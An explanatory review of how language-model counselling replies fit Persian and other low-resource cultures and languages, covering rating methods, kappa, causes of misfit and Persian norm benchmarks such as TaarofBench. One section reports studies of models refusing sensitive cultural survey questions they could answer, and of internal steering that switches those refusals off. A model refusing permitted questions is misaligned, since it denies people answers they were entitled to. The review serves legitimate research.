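# Cultural and linguistic fit of language-model replies in low-resource languages, and how it is assessed in counselling

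## What cultural and linguistic fit means, and how it is scored

Cultural fit is how well a reply's assumptions, advice and manner suit the norms and circumstances of the person receiving it. Linguistic fit is how natural the reply's wording, idiom and register (its level of formality and closeness) sound to a native speaker. Researchers began studying both because of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from English text but write in dozens of languages. A model can answer in grammatically correct Persian or Bangla and still use phrases no local speaker would use, or give advice no local counsellor would give.

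People now ask language models for help with family quarrels, low moods and medical worries, so researchers have started to score the replies for cultural and linguistic fit, using native speakers, clinicians and other language models as raters. Persian, which is spoken in Iran and, under the name Dari, in much of Afghanistan, is a good example of a language with little material from counselling, despite its many speakers and long written tradition.

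Researchers have no settled vocabulary for cultural and linguistic fit. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, found "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" used interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper. They propose using "awareness" for whether a system has the relevant knowledge, "sensitivity" for how it frames that knowledge, and "competence" for whether it adapts as the conversation goes on. All three describe a system, whereas fit describes how well one reply suits its reader, and a system with plenty of cultural knowledge may still produce replies that fit badly. For language, the nearest established term is sociolinguistic competence, the ability to understand and use language in the way a given culture expects. It is one of nine capabilities that *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of datasets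 and methods, draws from the literature.

Fluency is easily confused with fit. Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, collected 462 Reddit posts about distress from people of Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish background and scored models' replies separately for emotional support, cultural awareness and language quality. Language quality was nearly perfect for every model, so the researchers stopped analysing it. With a plain prompt, Aya-Expanse-8B averaged 4.58 out of 5 for emotional support but only 3.37 for cultural awareness. Naturalness of language also needs its own measure. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) introduced two, one for vocabulary and one for grammatical structure, and applied them in English, French and Chinese. Both work on a whole body of text, so they cannot show whether a particular reply sounds foreign.

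Cultural fit is also separate from accuracy. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example that Japanese workplaces value formality, which is true but becomes a stereotype when a model presents it as a rule for every office and generation. A reply can be courteous by English standards but miss taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people often do not mean offers and refusals literally. Fit can also conflict with clinical safety. Advice to be patient may suit a family's norms but endanger a woman whose relatives threaten her, while a blunt instruction to seek therapy may be clinically sound but, as Liu and colleagues point out, deepen shame where mental illness carries heavy stigma.

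Cultural fit is defined for an individual, and nationality is a poor stand-in for the individual. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to health advice. It simulates 60 users, ten from each of six cultures, including Afghan culture, and randomly sets each user to hold (+1) or reject (−1) each of the culture's values. Every norm of behaviour is based on one or more of these values. In the Afghan profile, for instance, hesitating to ask questions is based on respect for authority and politeness. A user follows a norm if the average score for its values is above zero, avoids it if the average is below zero, and is neutral if the average is zero. The model being tested receives earlier conversations that show these leanings but do not state the user's nationality, and then answers a health question.

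OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accommodated 51.7% of the norms that users avoided and 6.5% of those they followed. The 51.7% overstates how well the model adapted to users, since it scored 47.3% when given no conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues attribute the gap between avoided and followed norms to a "Western default", meaning that a reply that leaves out non-Western customs happens to suit people who have given up those customs. They combine the follow rate F and the avoid rate A by the harmonic mean, 2FA/(F + A), which stays low if either rate is low. For GPT-5.2 this gives 0.115, where an ordinary average would give 0.29.

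### An invented message and four ways to misfit it

In this invented example, a 27-year-old woman writes late at night, in colloquial Persian, that her parents have accepted a suitor she does not want. She refused, and her mother called her *cheshm darideh*. She lives with her parents and has no income. Her father listens only to her aunt. She ends with *delam az zendegi sard shode* ("my heart has gone cold from life").

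Wording and register come first because a reader notices them before any advice. Persian has a familiar "you", *to*, and a formal one, *shoma*, each with its own verb endings. A reply may open with *shoma*, switch to *to* halfway and finish in the style of an office letter, even though every sentence is grammatical. Stock phrases from English counselling can also sound wrong when translated word for word. "Your feelings are valid" becomes *ehsasat-e shoma mo'tabar ast*, but Persian speakers use *mo'tabar* to describe a passport or a reliable source. The mother's insult literally means "eye torn". *Translation and body-part terms* (Sharifian, 2012) explains it as a label for a girl who behaves improperly, for example by talking back to parents or elders. It also shows that in everyday Persian the eye is associated more with love, envy, greed and character than with understanding, so a literal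 translation can change the meaning.

The woman's last sentence contains an idiom of distress, a locally shared way of expressing suffering, often through the body or social trouble. *Del*, the word for heart in her sentence, refers to both the heart and the stomach, and Sharifian describes it as the general seat of emotion in Persian. *Suffering, hope, and entrapment*, a study of resilience in Afghanistan, records almost the same sentence among Dari speakers and links such expressions to embarrassment, frustration and loss of honour. Suggesting a hobby treats the sentence as a complaint of boredom, and recommending a heart examination treats it as a physical symptom. The sentence may also express hopelessness that calls for a direct question about her safety.

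Several Dari idioms have this kind of double meaning. *Jigar khun*, literally "liver-blood", is a sadness that may follow bereavement or, according to *Comparing the validity of the self reporting questionnaire*, any deeply disappointing or painful experience. *Fishar-e payin*, "low pressure", can mean lethargy as well as low blood pressure, so a model could mistake a person's exhaustion for low blood pressure and give advice about salt. Bangla idioms include *mone koshto*, suffering located in the heart-mind, and the borrowed English word "tension". Both appear in *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, a study of depression in urban Bangladesh. These idioms are not simply local names for psychiatric diagnoses. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of a Namibian idiom of trauma, explains that diagnostic categories aim to be free of personal and social context. Idioms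 relate symptoms to that context, and they may also carry less stigma.

It is uncertain how much harm results when a listener misses an idiom. *When a 'tired heart' gets lost in translation* (Sanford, 2026) reports on a review by Senyao Yu, Rachel Wu and Tania Rodriguez of how older Mandarin and Spanish speakers describe illness to American doctors. A patient who speaks of *qì dǔ*, "blocked air", may be grieving, but the literal translation could lead the doctor to look for asthma. The review gives no evidence that specific mistranslations lead to poor outcomes, and Yu, Wu and Rodriguez propose experiments to find out. Meanwhile, they advise asking the patient what the feeling is like. Asking also suits a language model better than relying on a memorised glossary, because speakers of one language do not share every idiom. *Cultural Adaptation of CBT for Afghan Refugees in Europe* reports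 that some participants in a group programme for Farsi- and Dari-speaking refugees in Germany did not understand certain idioms.

A reply can use the right words and still make wrong assumptions about family and religion. It may treat the marriage as the woman's private decision and her parents as an obstacle, though she wrote as a daughter who wants to refuse the suitor and keep her family. More generally, Liu and colleagues write that advice to cut ties with relatives for personal happiness may strike the reader as offensive or immoral if it ignores the weight of family duty. Urging her to obey her parents as a religious duty would be no better, because it infers her faith from her language when nothing in her message shows whether she is devout.

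Fit also depends on the advice itself. "Set a boundary and move out for a while" assumes she has an income and somewhere to go, and an American helpline number is useless to her. A more fitting reply would start with the help available to her. It would ask whether the aunt she has already mentioned would speak to her father, and what might happen at home if the aunt did. Raters disagree about whether a reply should work within a family norm that harms the person asking.

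A rater can infer little about the other layers from a fault at one of them. A stiff reply that sounds translated might still contain the sensible suggestion about the aunt, and a warm, colloquial one might advise packing a bag. A single "quality" score would not distinguish between these faults.

### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language has little text, annotated data or evaluation material for training and testing models, relative to its number of speakers. Annotated data is text that people have labelled, for example by marking where a writer expresses distress. Whether a language counts as low-resource is a matter of degree and depends on the task. Bangla has well over 200 million speakers but far less digital text per speaker than German. Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026) write in *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* that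 Arabic is a large language for AI to draw on, but that models' Arabic is still not as good as their English.

Persian is hard to place on this scale. It has much more text than most languages, including newspapers, blogs, a large Wikipedia and a thousand years of literature, which largely explains why models write it fluently. But counselling data is scarce, because real sessions are confidential and few people have had the money or permission to record, anonymise and label them. One of the Persian resources, HamRaz, is a set of therapy conversations that language models generated, and Liu and colleagues class it as synthetic. Such data can supply vocabulary and a format for sessions, but it is weak evidence of how Iranians talk to a counsellor, because the model that wrote it may have the same habits a researcher wants to detect.

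### Why psychotherapy treats culture as part of quality

Therapists faced the problem of fit long before chatbots existed. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on patterns of thought and behaviour, was developed in Western clinics, and its worked examples and goals reflect that origin. Cultural adaptation means changing a therapy to suit the language, values and circumstances of a particular group. A framework by Guillermo Bernal and colleagues, which Demetry and colleagues used in their study, lists eight things to adapt: language, persons, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context. The list covers much more than translation, and most of its items have a counterpart in the reply to the woman with the unwanted suitor.

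The case for culturally adapting therapy rests on trials. *The effectiveness of adapted psychological interventions for people from ethnic minority groups* (Arundell, Barnett and colleagues, 2021) pooled 30 comparisons of adapted therapy with other active treatment and found a difference of g = −0.43 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to −0.25). Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and a negative value here means fewer symptoms after the adapted therapy. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* cites an earlier estimate that is similar in size, 0.45 across 76 studies, and a range of 0.23 to 0.75 from later reviews.

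A more recent meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Wakif, Ip and colleagues, 2026), pooled 16 randomised trials with 4,787 participants and found less clear-cut results. For anxiety the estimate was g = −0.86, with an interval from −1.66 (a very large benefit) to −0.07 (almost none). For depression it was −0.59, which was not statistically significant, and correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced it to −0.34. For both outcomes, about 96% of the variation between trials reflected real differences rather than chance, and Wakif and colleagues treat the pooled figures as descriptive summaries.

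The comparison groups matter more than the size of the effects. Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care or a waiting list, so they can show that it works better than what patients would otherwise have had, but not whether the adaptation contributed anything. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, a paper on therapy with Asian American families, notes more generally that only a handful of studies have found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT. Arundell and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of adaptation, though their active comparisons include other treatments as well as unadapted versions of the same one. Most of their studies also changed several things at once, so they could not isolate the change that helped. They found some sign of greater benefits from changes to the service, such as where and in what form people receive treatment,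 which a chatbot cannot reproduce by changing its wording.

So the trials give decent support to the claim that culture belongs in any account of good therapy. They apply to a single written reply from a machine only by analogy, because they tested courses of treatment, mostly with human therapists. Wakif and colleagues excluded apps and other digital formats.

Psychotherapy has also supplied a questionnaire for judging counsellors, the Cross-Cultural Counselling Inventory-Revised (CCCI-R). LaFromboise, Coleman and Hernandez (1991), in *Development and Factor Structure of the Cross-Cultural Counseling Inventory-Revised*, based it on a professional definition of cross-cultural competence that covers beliefs and attitudes, knowledge, and skills. The rater marks agreement with each of 20 statements from 1 to 6. Ten statements concern counselling skill, six socio-political awareness and four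 cultural sensitivity. Harun, Wan Jaafar and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability and validity of adapted cross-cultural counselling inventory-revised*, stress that it was made for supervisors or trained observers, although later researchers often gave it to clients or to the counsellors themselves.

Harun and colleagues translated the CCCI-R into Malay, split two double-barrelled statements and had 38 supervisors fill it in for 205 trainees. They found good consistency between raters, with an agreement coefficient of 0.82. They also cite an earlier result in which total CCCI-R scores correlated at just 0.04 with totals on a questionnaire where counsellors assess their own multicultural skill, which casts doubt on treating "cultural competence" as a single thing.

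Parts of the inventory lose their meaning when applied to a language model. One statement, in the client wording printed in *TPC Journal V8, Issue 4*, is that the counsellor "is aware of his or her own cultural heritage", and another concerns non-verbal messages. Researchers therefore borrow from the CCCI-R selectively. Liu and colleagues took three criteria for cultural awareness from it: understanding the social and political system around the writer, knowing the culture, and seeing the problem in its cultural context. They also put CCCI-R guidelines into some of the prompts they tested, so a model that followed its instructions closely would tend to score well even if readers felt no better understood.

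### Scales, rankings, model judges and kappa

The most common tool is the Likert scale, a set of ordered options such as 1 to 5. Demetry and colleagues used one to ask Arabic speakers how far a therapy text reflected, among other things, the dialect and jargon of their culture. Likert scales are easy to use and their scores can be averaged, but raters may use the numbers differently, with one giving a 3 where another would give a 4. And when nearly every reply earns a 5, as happened with language quality in the study by Liu and colleagues, the scores can't be used to distinguish between replies.

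Having raters choose the best reply, rather than score each one, avoids the problem of private standards. Liu and colleagues had two people from each culture choose among replies to the same post. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best reply was good. The best of six replies to the woman with the unwanted suitor might still be advice to move out.

Both methods need annotators, people who label, score or rank replies, but those who know the right language are scarce and work slowly. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares replies in their place. Varadarajan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a checklist for each simulated user, with one recommendation for each norm the user followed or avoided, and then count how many recommendations a reply met. The same model had helped generate the earlier conversations and was one of the five models tested,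 so its scoring could favour its own habits. As a check, two people labelled 50 replies. They agreed with each other on 74%, and the judge agreed with one on 64% and with the other on 62%.

Percentages like these are hard to read, because two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of replies on which the raters agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

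Suppose two annotators each read 100 replies and each call 90 of them appropriate. They both call the same 82 appropriate. The remaining counts follow:

| | B: appropriate | B: not appropriate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: appropriate | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| A: not appropriate | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 82 + 2 = 84 replies, so p_o = 0.84. Two people who labelled replies "appropriate" at random 90% of the time would both use the label for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and both withhold it for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement p_e is therefore 0.82, and κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The table shows that at least one annotator objected to 18 replies, but both objected to only two of them. They agree that most replies are acceptable but hardly agree on which ones are not, even though the unacceptable replies are the reason for the study.

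Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the same two people had agreed on 84 replies with an even split, 42 that both accepted and 42 that both rejected, chance agreement would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.68. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, and the full table of ratings is more informative than percent agreement or kappa alone. On a 1-to-5 scale, unweighted kappa also treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted versions give partial credit for ratings that are close.

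In the human check in *CCBENCH*, κ, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on the share of the 50 replies that each rater accepted. Varadarajan and colleagues call their automatic scoring a "robust proxy" for human judgement. If every rater had accepted half of the replies, the reported agreement percentages would give a κ of 0.48 between the two people and 0.24 to 0.28 between the automatic judge and each of them. If every rater had accepted only a quarter, near the rate at which the better models met users' norms, chance agreement would be 62.5%. The κ between the two people would then be about 0.31, and the judge would agree with them about as often as expected by chance.

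## How training mostly on English leads to misfit

Developers train a language model in stages, all dominated by English. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good replies. In preference training, developers adjust it towards the replies that raters, or a model standing in for them, score higher. Researchers have proposed a cause of misfit at each stage. They have often shown that the proposed mechanism exists, but less often that it makes replies to Persian speakers fit worse.

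### The language mix of pretraining text

A language model learns to predict text, so it tends to produce whatever usually comes next in its training text. If most of the family quarrels in that text come from American advice columns, the model will most likely give the advice an American columnist would, and it can give that advice in any language it has learned.

Developers seldom publish the language mix of their training data, so outsiders estimate it from the web, especially from Common Crawl. Many developers use this free archive of web pages, which its own staff describe as biased towards English. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl and Persian of 0.70%, or about 58 to 1. It also cites W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages and puts English at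 49.6% and Persian at 0.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* estimates that English accounts for only 20.08% of pages on the whole web and Persian for 0.86%, or about 23 to 1. These are shares of pages or websites, not words, and developers filter and reweight pages before training, so a given model's mix could differ from all of these estimates.

A small share of the web is still a lot of text. Matina, a Persian collection from 2025, holds 72.9 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). But Mortazavi and colleagues warn that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections, while clinical notes, private dialogue and regional usage remain sparse. A model may therefore have few examples of how a daughter writes about her parents in a private message.

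The existing evidence is correlational. The cleanest test would be to train otherwise identical models on different language mixes and compare their replies. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to about 80 models in English and 13 other languages, including Persian and Bangla. On questions that need no local knowledge, the models did better in English, and the deficit was smaller for languages with more resources (r = 0.84 across the 13 languages). This is good evidence that models have a weaker command of languages with little text. It doesn't show that more text would improve the advice, and *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) concludes that cultural competence takes more than adding text in one language.

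### Tokenisation

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list from the strings that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while a Persian word may be split into several.

*Delam sard shode* ("my heart has gone cold") is a shortened form of the last sentence in the invented message. It has nine letters in Persian script, which leaves out most short vowels. The splits below are illustrations, and the actual split depends on the tokeniser.

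| Text | Possible split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English, whole words | my · heart · has · gone · cold | 5 |
| Persian, whole words | *delam · sard · shode* | 3 |
| Persian, meaningful parts | *del · am · sard · shod · e* | 5 |
| Persian, single letters | d · l · m · s · r · d · sh · d · h | 9 |

Splitting a word into meaningful tokens, such as *del* ("heart") and *am* ("my"), can help because the model can reuse what it has learned about each. If the word is split into single letters, the model has to reassemble it before it can connect it with sadness. Longer sequences also take more computation to process and use up more of the limited amount of text that a model can handle at once.

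The usual measure is the number of tokens per word. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) gives 1.3 for English and 1.7 for German with the tokeniser of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Newer tokenisers need fewer than the 7.5 tokens per Hindi word that GPT-2 needed in 2019, but the gap with English hasn't closed for every language. For Sindhi, which like Persian uses a form of the Arabic script, *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports 2.9 with Llama 3.2 and 2.3 with Gemma 3, against 1.15 with a tokeniser made for the language. Persian probably needs fewer tokens per word than Sindhi because it has far more text.

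Tokenisation is the proposed cause that has been tested most directly. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers. The training text was 40% English and 15% each Persian, Chinese, Turkish and Italian. Native speakers translated 40 easy questions and then altered them as real users might, with changes such as typing errors, colloquial wording or Persian typed in Latin letters. Typing errors and similar noise cut accuracy by 21% on average in the other languages and by 15% in English.

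Yet cutting words into more pieces did not reliably make a model more fragile. The tokeniser that was most robust on average had only 32,000 tokens, learned entirely from English, although its model did less well on the unaltered questions. ByT5, which cuts text into single bytes, also beat most of the others. Altıntaş and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions to test whether a model copes with messy text, and did not examine cultural fit. Tokenisation may help explain why a model has trouble with a hurried message in Latin-letter Persian, but it is a poor explanation for why a model advises someone to move out.

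### English-like processing inside the model

Interpretability researchers use a tool called the logit lens to see which word a model's unfinished result is closest to at each layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) reports that researchers using Llama 2 in 2024 found that prompts in languages other than English often passed through English-like representations in the middle layers, even when the model replied in the language of the prompt.

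Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carried much of the meaning, the models first produced representations close to English and then translated them. Schut and colleagues also changed the models' output by adding chosen patterns to the internal computation, and patterns derived from English worked better than patterns derived from the language in use. This shows that the finding is not just an artifact of how the representations were measured. They did not test Persian.

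Newer work suggests that languages share only part of this internal structure. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examined Qwen3-32B, a model developed in China, in 31 languages. In each language, they measured the internal direction that separates the model's ordinary assistant manner from its behaviour when playing a character. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Similarity to English ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.97. Languages with a larger share of web pages were generally closer to English, though Chinese was an exception. The helpful assistant that developers shaped in English may therefore differ somewhat in a language with little text.

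If a model chooses what to say using representations close to English and then translates, we would expect it to produce phrases such as *ehsasat-e shoma mo'tabar ast*. But a representation closest to the English word "heart" need not carry an American idea of the heart. The concept may be one that many languages share, with the English word as its nearest label. The evidence for English-like processing is fairly strong in the languages Schut and colleagues tested, but the claim that it causes misfit is still an inference. Testing that claim would require altering the English-like component and having Persian speakers rate the replies before and after.

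### Instruction data translated from English

Writing thousands of example conversations in Persian is expensive, so a developer may translate an English set. The translated conversations keep the original situations, such as a teenager without a date for the school dance, an employee with a complaint for the personnel department, or a patient whose insurer won't pay for therapy. They also keep the English phrasing, so a model trained on many of them may open every Persian reply by thanking the writer for sharing, because the English replies did.

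Translation is common enough in Persian work to make this plausible. For *ELAB*, Pourbahman, Rajabi and colleagues translated four English collections to build Persian tests of safety, fairness and social norms, and added newly generated and naturally collected Persian material. Mortazavi and colleagues' list of Persian resources includes more than a million Persian–English sentence pairs drawn mainly from literary translations and 554,621 lines of film subtitles. But ELAB is test data, and the sentence pairs are used mainly to train translation systems, so neither shows how translated instructions affect a chatbot.

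This is the least tested of the causes. A suitable experiment, similar to *TokSuite*, would tune one copy of a model on translated conversations and another on the same number of conversations written by Iranians, then have native speakers score the replies without knowing which copy produced them.

### Preference and safety training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, adjusts a model directly from raters' comparisons of replies to the same request. Developers use preference training to teach models, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. If the raters come from only a few countries, their sense of what is kind, polite or safe can become the default everywhere. Mortazavi and colleagues list preference data among the resources Persian lacks, so Persian speakers have little chance to correct that default.

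Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Alignment Veto* that this safety training often stops a model from expressing what it knows about a culture, without removing that knowledge. They tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about values, using 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, including Iran. The models came from seven families and included versions saved before and after each stage of training. The researchers classed the questions as benign (47), moderate (788) or sensitive (29), according to how strongly they expected safety training to affect the answers. The sensitive questions covered topics such as domestic violence, gender equality, religious tolerance and acceptance of LGBTQ+ people.

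They put each question in three ways. One version mentioned no nationality, one asked the model to imagine being, say, Iranian, and one asked how an average Iranian would respond. Each came in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish, with bilingual speakers checking the machine translations. The score compares the model's answer ŷ with the country's average answer y on a scale running from y_min to y_max:

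score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min)

Suppose Iranians average 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2. The score is 1 − 1.4/3, or 0.53. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues rescaled the probabilities it had given each valid option at the start of its reply so that they added up to 1. If options 1 to 4 then had probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected answer would be 3.2 and the score 0.93, so the model would have refused a question on which its internal estimate was close to the survey average.

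On sensitive questions, these hidden estimates scored 0.718 on average, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The hidden estimates scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had gone through at least some alignment training. After the final training stage, models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. In OLMo-32B, an open model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after instruction tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a last round of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the questions it still answered went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667, though it should have fallen if training had erased the knowledge.

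Zahraei and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, they strengthened or weakened an internal direction associated with refusing, which moved refusals from 0% to 100% of 20 test items. In Tulu-3-8B, they took questions that the model answered for one country and refused for another, and copied internal activity from the answered case into the refused one. This turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, while copying in the opposite direction turned only 7 of 48 answers into refusals. The refusal can therefore be switched off, but the resulting answer may not fit the country in the question, because the copied activity came from a question about a different country.

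The evidence for hidden knowledge is weaker than the interventions suggest. A difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. An expected value also tends to fall nearer a national average than a single chosen option does, which favours the hidden estimates. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a measurement artefact would not be confined to sensitive topics, and they found no such gap on the moderate questions. They also found that the full distribution of hidden probabilities, not only its mean, was closer to the human responses. However, when they widened the sensitive group to 222 questions using ratings from other models, the difference in average score disappeared.

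Three people checked 500 replies that a model judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer, often after a disclaimer. Correcting these labels reduced the excess refusal of sensitive questions from 7.3 to 6.2 points across all 26 models, but slightly strengthened the evidence for hidden knowledge.

Prompting in the local language lowered the scores. The table gives the average change across all models after a switch from English:

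| Question put as | Arabic | Persian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine you are…" | −0.016 | −0.036 | −0.054 |
| "How would an average…" | −0.033 | −0.092 | −0.076 |

Zahraei and colleagues say they cannot separate cultural understanding from weaker command of the language here. The loss is also not universal, since *We Politely Insist* reports that models handle taarof better with Persian prompts. When prompted in Arabic, models based their answers partly on the language of the prompt instead of the country, giving the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English.

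Zahraei and colleagues did not vary who supplied the preferences, so their results provide little evidence about the raters' influence. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, had the largest excess of refusals, at 37.6 points, so Western raters can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 had almost no excess and the highest accuracy on sensitive questions, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem. The study provides good evidence that later training adds refusals on these topics, and moderate evidence that models have accurate estimates in some of the cases where they refuse. It contains no counselling conversations, and matching a national average is a different aim from fitting one person.

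### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may give an Iranian woman unsuitable advice because it never learned how families like hers settle a marriage proposal, or because it learned this but fails to use it. More and better Persian training material would help in the first case but do little good in the second, which calls for different prompts or changes to the later training stages.

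Some findings suggest that models lack cultural knowledge. *MELAC* (2025), a collection of Persian tests, found weaknesses on distinctly Iranian tasks even in OpenAI's models, which did best overall, and in models tuned for Persian. Heierli, Ganjineh and Gavagnin (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities in Low-Resource Contexts*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek to answer in an assigned role, which improved their match with Iranian norms only modestly. If the models had the knowledge and only needed prompting to use it, the role should have helped much more. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and MELAC found that larger models within a family did better.

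Misfit may arise because models don't use cultural knowledge they already have. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better on English questions that named the culture than on local-language questions that left it unstated. Adding even a word or two from the culture to the local-language questions closed most of the gap. A hint that small could not have supplied facts the models lacked. However, naming the culture also made answers more stereotyped.

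*The Masked Advantage* tries to separate knowledge from command of the language. Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability on a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions, then took two differences between the local language and English. The difference on general questions reflects command of the language. The difference on questions about local culture reflects command of the language plus access to local knowledge. Subtracting one from the other leaves the access:

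access to local knowledge = difference on cultural questions − difference on general questions

For the group of languages that includes Persian, the average difference on general questions was −0.76, so the odds of a correct answer were about half those in English. On cultural questions the difference was only −0.07. Subtracting the general difference from the cultural one gives the local language an advantage of about 0.7, and Zhang and colleagues found such an advantage in 98% of combinations of model and language. They conclude that a model's weak command of a language often hides its cultural knowledge.

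Zhang and colleagues' method may overstate Persian's advantage in local knowledge. The general questions came from an English test and were translated into Persian, while the cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English. Any loss in translation would lower Persian scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both errors would enlarge the apparent advantage. Zhang and colleagues assume that translation leaves difficulty unchanged, and had native speakers discard poor translations of the cultural questions to make that more likely. PersianMind, a model adapted to Persian, had a smaller language deficit than general models, but its advantage in local knowledge was 0.16 lower than theirs. Further training seems to have improved its Persian without adding much knowledge of Iran.

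Each explanation fits some of the 29 sensitive questions in *The Alignment Veto*. On 11, models often refused to answer but had fairly accurate estimates, which fits unused knowledge. On nine, mostly about gender equality, they answered readily but wrongly, which fits missing or distorted knowledge. They did well on the remaining nine. Asking about an average citizen instead of mentioning no nationality raised scores on sensitive questions by 0.081, more than twice the gain from asking the model to imagine being one. But it also produced a narrower range of answers than the imagined-citizen prompt did, and one further from the real spread of opinion. For the woman with the unwanted suitor, a reply aimed at the average Iranian family might be no better than one aimed at an American family.

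A model may also state a custom correctly but fail to apply it. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* reports that all the models it tested did 21% worse at applying Iranian customs in scenarios than at recalling facts about them. In its opening example, a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model that can describe this ritual may still take the first refusal literally. Naming the culture in the prompt may not help, because the model must also recognise when the custom applies.

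A researcher could tell which kind of failure affects the reply to the invented message by separately asking the model what *cheshm darideh* means when a mother says it to her daughter. A wrong explanation would suggest that the model lacks the knowledge. If the explanation is right but the reply to the daughter treats the insult as a remark about her eyes, the model has the knowledge but isn't using it, and more Persian text is unlikely to help.

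## Benchmark tests of Persian social norms

Researchers can directly test whether a model can apply Iranian customs by giving it a benchmark, a large set of questions with agreed answers, and counting how many it gets right. Iranians have usually written or checked the answers in Persian benchmarks. In some benchmarks the model chooses between options, while in others it writes a few words or takes part in a conversation. The same model can do well in one format and badly in another.

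### Taarof and TaarofBench

Besides refusing food, taarof includes declining a gift before accepting it, playing down a compliment, and holding back at a door so that an older person can go first. Whether an offer is sincere depends on who makes it, where, and how often they repeat it. At the end of a ride, for example, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." This is a courtesy, and an Iranian passenger would insist on paying rather than say thank you and get out.

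In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues describe how they built TaarofBench, a benchmark of taarof, or Persian ritual politeness. They identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references, wrote 150 scenarios, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each, making 450 in total. Five native speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics or social science reviewed the scenarios. The expected answers therefore come mainly from writing about taarof, checked by native speakers.

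Each scenario specifies a place, two roles, some background and an opening line. The model replies in its role without seeing the answer key, which describes what a suitable reply would do. GPT-4 then rates whether the reply meets that description. Its ratings matched human ratings on 94% of a sample of 50.

About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, a boss getting up for coffee offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be out of place. In one of these, an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting, and the chief executive should try it because refusing could seem disrespectful. A model therefore can't score well just by declining every offer.

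Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian. They also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people in three groups of 11. One group was made up of heritage speakers, who learned Persian from their families while growing up elsewhere.

| | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, English prompts | 34–42% | 76–93% |
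| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

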